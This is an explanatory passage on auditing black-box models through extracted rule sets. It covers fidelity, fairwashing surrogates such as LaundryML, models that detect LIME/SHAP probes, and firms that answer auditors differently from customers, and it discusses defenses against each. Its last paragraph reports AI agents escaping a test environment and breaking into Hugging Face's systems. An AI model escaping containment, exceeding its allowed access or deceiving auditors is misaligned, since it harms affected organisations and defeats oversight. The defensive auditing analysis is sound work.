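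A claim that a model never uses a feature is harder still to support, because a rule set can match a network while using a different feature, as in the earlier example of income and neighborhood. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity. In their example, two numerical features are always equal in the data. The model answers yes when the prohibited feature $x_2$ is at least 0, and the rule set answers yes when the permitted feature $x_1$ is at least 0, so they agree on every case in the data. They would disagree on a made-up case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, but a fidelity score computed from the data never includes such a case.

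An exact translation avoids these problems but is usually too long to read. Attribution graphs can't support a claim of absence either, since each one describes a single prompt.

### Rule sets chosen to look fair

An extracted summary can miss some of a model's behavior because it is an approximation, but a company can also choose a summary to hide something. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. It measures unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favorable answers, such as the approval rates for women and men.

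Changing a small share of a network's answers can hide a gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a network approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A rule set that rejects 50 of the approved men and approves 50 of the rejected women has no gap, and it agrees with the network on 900 of 1,000 people. If the smaller group makes up a share $s$ of the population and the gap is $g$, changing $s \times g$ of the answers is enough to remove the gap. With a minority of 10% and a 20-point gap, that is 2% of the answers, so a rule set that shows no gap could have 98% fidelity.

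Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program, LaundryML, that searches for rule sets of this kind. It works on the people who have complained, whom they call the suing group:

1. The program labels each person with the black box's decision.
2. It runs a modified version of CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list for a given objective. (In a rule list, the first rule that applies gives the answer.) The objective is to minimize
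$$(1-\beta) \times \text{disagreement} + \beta \times \text{unfairness} + \lambda K ,$$
where $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much unfairness and length count.
3. It removes one of the list's conditions from the vocabulary and searches again, and repeats this until it has 50 lists.

Aïvodji and colleagues chose the rule list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half of the black box's unfairness. Their main black boxes were random forests. On Adult Income, the forest's gap between men and women was 0.13, and the chosen list had a gap of 0.058 and a fidelity of 90.8%. On data about criminal offenders in Florida, the forest's gap between racial groups was 0.17, and the chosen list had a gap of 0.080 and a fidelity of 74.8%.

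The Florida list has such low fidelity that an auditor could reasonably reject it for that alone. The Adult Income list is more worrying, because a list of similar length built without trying to narrow the gap might not be much more faithful. By the calculation above, narrowing the gap requires changing at most 3.6% of the answers, but the list differs from the forest on 9.2%. Most of the disagreement must therefore have another cause, probably the simple form of the rules.

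A tool that ranks features by influence also rated the chosen lists as fair. Gender fell from second place to last on Adult Income, and race fell from fifth to thirteenth on the Florida data. The program could also justify single decisions. In the Adult Income test, the forest rejected 2,634 women whose neighborhoods in the data showed a gap. For each of them, the program found a rule list that also rejected her but had no gap among similar people.

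These lists were fitted to the people who complained, but *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that testing such surrogates on other people usually fails to expose them. The study fitted surrogates that were at least 50% less unfair than the black box, using four data sets and several kinds of black box, including neural networks. Among these surrogates, logistic regressions, which give each feature a fixed weight, kept a fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on the Florida data and 90% on credit card defaults. (The credit card result is weaker evidence, because the black boxes there had gaps of at most four points.) Fidelity and unfairness were similar on people not used to fit the surrogates. One surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network also had 93% to 95% fidelity to three other models trained on the same task.

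### What law students trusted

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such summaries change people's minds. They surveyed 47 law students who knew at least something about bail decisions. The students most wanted a risk model to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then used the records of about 32,000 defendants to build a rule-based model that included race and gender, left out the other two features, and was 83.3% accurate.

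Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main study. Each saw either the model or one of three rule sets extracted from it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First rule set | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
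| Second rule set | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third rule set | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

The students had read a warning that the rules showed correlations rather than causes. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but a difference between about one in ten and seven in ten is unlikely to be chance. Fidelity can't explain the results, since students trusted the most faithful rule set almost the least. In their written reasons, students mainly cited whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

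The remaining six students could explore the model interactively, for instance by requesting rules organized by race, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to measure the benefit of interactive exploration, but the result suggests that, as a precaution, the auditor rather than the company should decide which features a rule set has to include.

### Detecting a misleading summary

An auditor who has the network's decisions and knows who belongs to which group can most reliably avoid being misled by calculating the gap from those decisions instead of the rule set's. This would immediately reveal the bank's 20-point gap. Detecting a deceptive summary is a separate problem, which matters when the auditor needs to know whether the company has been honest.

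One method compares how the surrogate errs in each group. In the example with 500 men and 500 women, fidelity is 90% for both, so reporting a single figure per group would reveal nothing. Splitting the figures by the network's answer reveals the trick:

| | Network's approvals that the rules also approve | Network's rejections that the rules approve |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 83% | 0% |
| Women | 100% | 17% |

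In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a test that measures how far apart the two groups' rates are. In their experiments, the measure was much larger for surrogates built to deceive than for honest ones. A company trying to pass the test could only produce surrogates with gaps above 10 percentage points, which largely defeats the purpose of deceiving.

The same paper proves that an imperfect surrogate of an unfair model can understate the unfairness without any intent to deceive. Suppose the surrogate approves a share $T$ of the people whom the network approves and a share $F$ of those whom it rejects, in both groups alike. Then

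$$\text{gap of the surrogate} = (T - F) \times \text{gap of the network}.$$

With $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.1$, a 20-point gap shrinks to 16 points in the summary, so a smaller gap there does not prove fairwashing. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some difference in fidelity between groups is inevitable, and that in general nobody can rule out fairwashing completely.

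Aïvodji and colleagues (2021) suggest that auditors calculate the range of unfairness among all surrogates with a given fidelity. If the range is wide, a faithful surrogate with a small gap is weak evidence of fairness. They found a wider range for Adult Income than for the Florida data.

Another attack exploits the inputs that an explanation program feeds to a model. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that score each feature's contribution to a single decision, alter the input and observe how the output changes. The altered inputs often differ from real data, so a model can detect them and give unbiased outputs for them while discriminating against real people. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated this attack and reports that its quality measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. This work concerns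 feature scores, not rule sets, but TREPAN also generates unrealistic cases, such as pregnant men, and would be vulnerable to the same attack.

### Using a readable model in the first place

Rudin recommends using models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that an explanation agreeing with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that an auditor who can't tell which 10% can't trust the explanation or the model. Unless it was too long to read, an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary, because one could use the explanation instead. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

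She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. On the Florida data, CORELS found a rule list that performs about as well as COMPAS:

- if the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest;
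- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. LaundryML generated its misleading rule lists with a modified version of CORELS, the algorithm that produced this list. But a court using the CORELS list would decide by its rules, so there would be no hidden model for them to misrepresent.

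Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well, or, as a weaker version, requiring companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The main objection, as Lakkaraju and Bastani write, is that complex models typically perform better than readable ones, so it is often preferable to use them. Craven and Shavlik's results fit this claim, but they compared networks only with greedy tree learners, which Rudin considers a weak baseline. The ban would still allow complex models where no readable model performs as well, which is the case for the tasks people give to large language models.

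The other objection is that auditors rarely choose the system. Aïvodji and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that a readable design requires the cooperation of whoever trains and uses the model, but an auditor may face a company that keeps its model hidden. Rudin's advice is therefore aimed at developers and lawmakers. An auditor with labeled data can still follow part of it by training a short rule list on the same task and comparing its accuracy with the black box's. If the list does as well, the auditor can report that the black box is no more accurate, though this doesn't explain how the black box works.

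### What a summary is good for

An auditor who can't replace the model can still use its summary to decide what to investigate. As in the debt example, each rule is a hypothesis that the auditor can confirm or refute with a few queries to the model.

The inputs on which the rules and the network disagree are at least as useful as the rules. In the hidden employer example, the 1,000 affected applicants are 0.1% of all applications but 2% of the 50,000 disagreements. An auditor who reviews 150 random disagreements has a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected applicant, but would have to review about 3,000 random applications for the same chance. One case may not be enough to recognize the pattern, so the auditor could also run a rule learner on the disagreements alone, where a condition on the employer is easier to find. This works only for behavior that the rules don't reproduce and that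 changes the network's answer, so a network that rejects the right people for a bad reason may produce no disagreements.

Only a proof can support a claim that a network never does something, and proof is most practical for a single narrow rule. For example, an auditor might try to prove that the network never predicts default when income is between 80 and 100, debt is below 5 and the other features stay within given ranges. Such a proof covers every input in that region and none outside it. It requires the network's weights and, as Wurm's result implies, may take too long even for a short rule. Compact proofs don't replace it, because they guarantee a minimum accuracy without showing where the errors are.

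An audit report should give the summary's fidelity for each group, for each of the network's answers, and for the cases the network gets wrong, alongside the fidelity of always giving the same answer.

### What auditors can demand

All of these checks depend on the company giving auditors honest answers. A program like TREPAN extracts rules from the answers it receives, so if the company answers auditors differently from customers, the rules may faithfully describe a model that no customer uses. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists several defenses. Auditors can compare the answers with their prior knowledge or with an independent source, hide their test cases among many others, or ask for cryptographic proofs of fairness. The paper also covers the case where a company colludes with one of several auditors. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), designing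 audits that withstand advanced manipulation remains an open problem.

More access to a model would help with some audit tasks. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits that varied the number of queries, the size of the auditor's own model and how many of the target's hidden layers the auditor could read. For estimating the gap between two groups, more queries and a larger auditing model mattered more than access to hidden layers. For detecting whether a developer had swapped the real answer to one query for the answer to another, that access was decisive. Both tests used small classifiers trained by the researchers, so the results may not transfer to large systems.

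The law has been vague about explanations. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", but Rudin wrote in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation of such a decision had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. In 2022, Shamsabadi and colleagues still described this ambiguity as an opening for fairwashing. Goyal and colleagues cite recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union as part of a move toward mandatory audits and assessments, but they also cite earlier research that found no clear standards for an effective audit.

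Outside investigators had little access after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents". The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't confirm hypotheses about its behavior by testing them on it.
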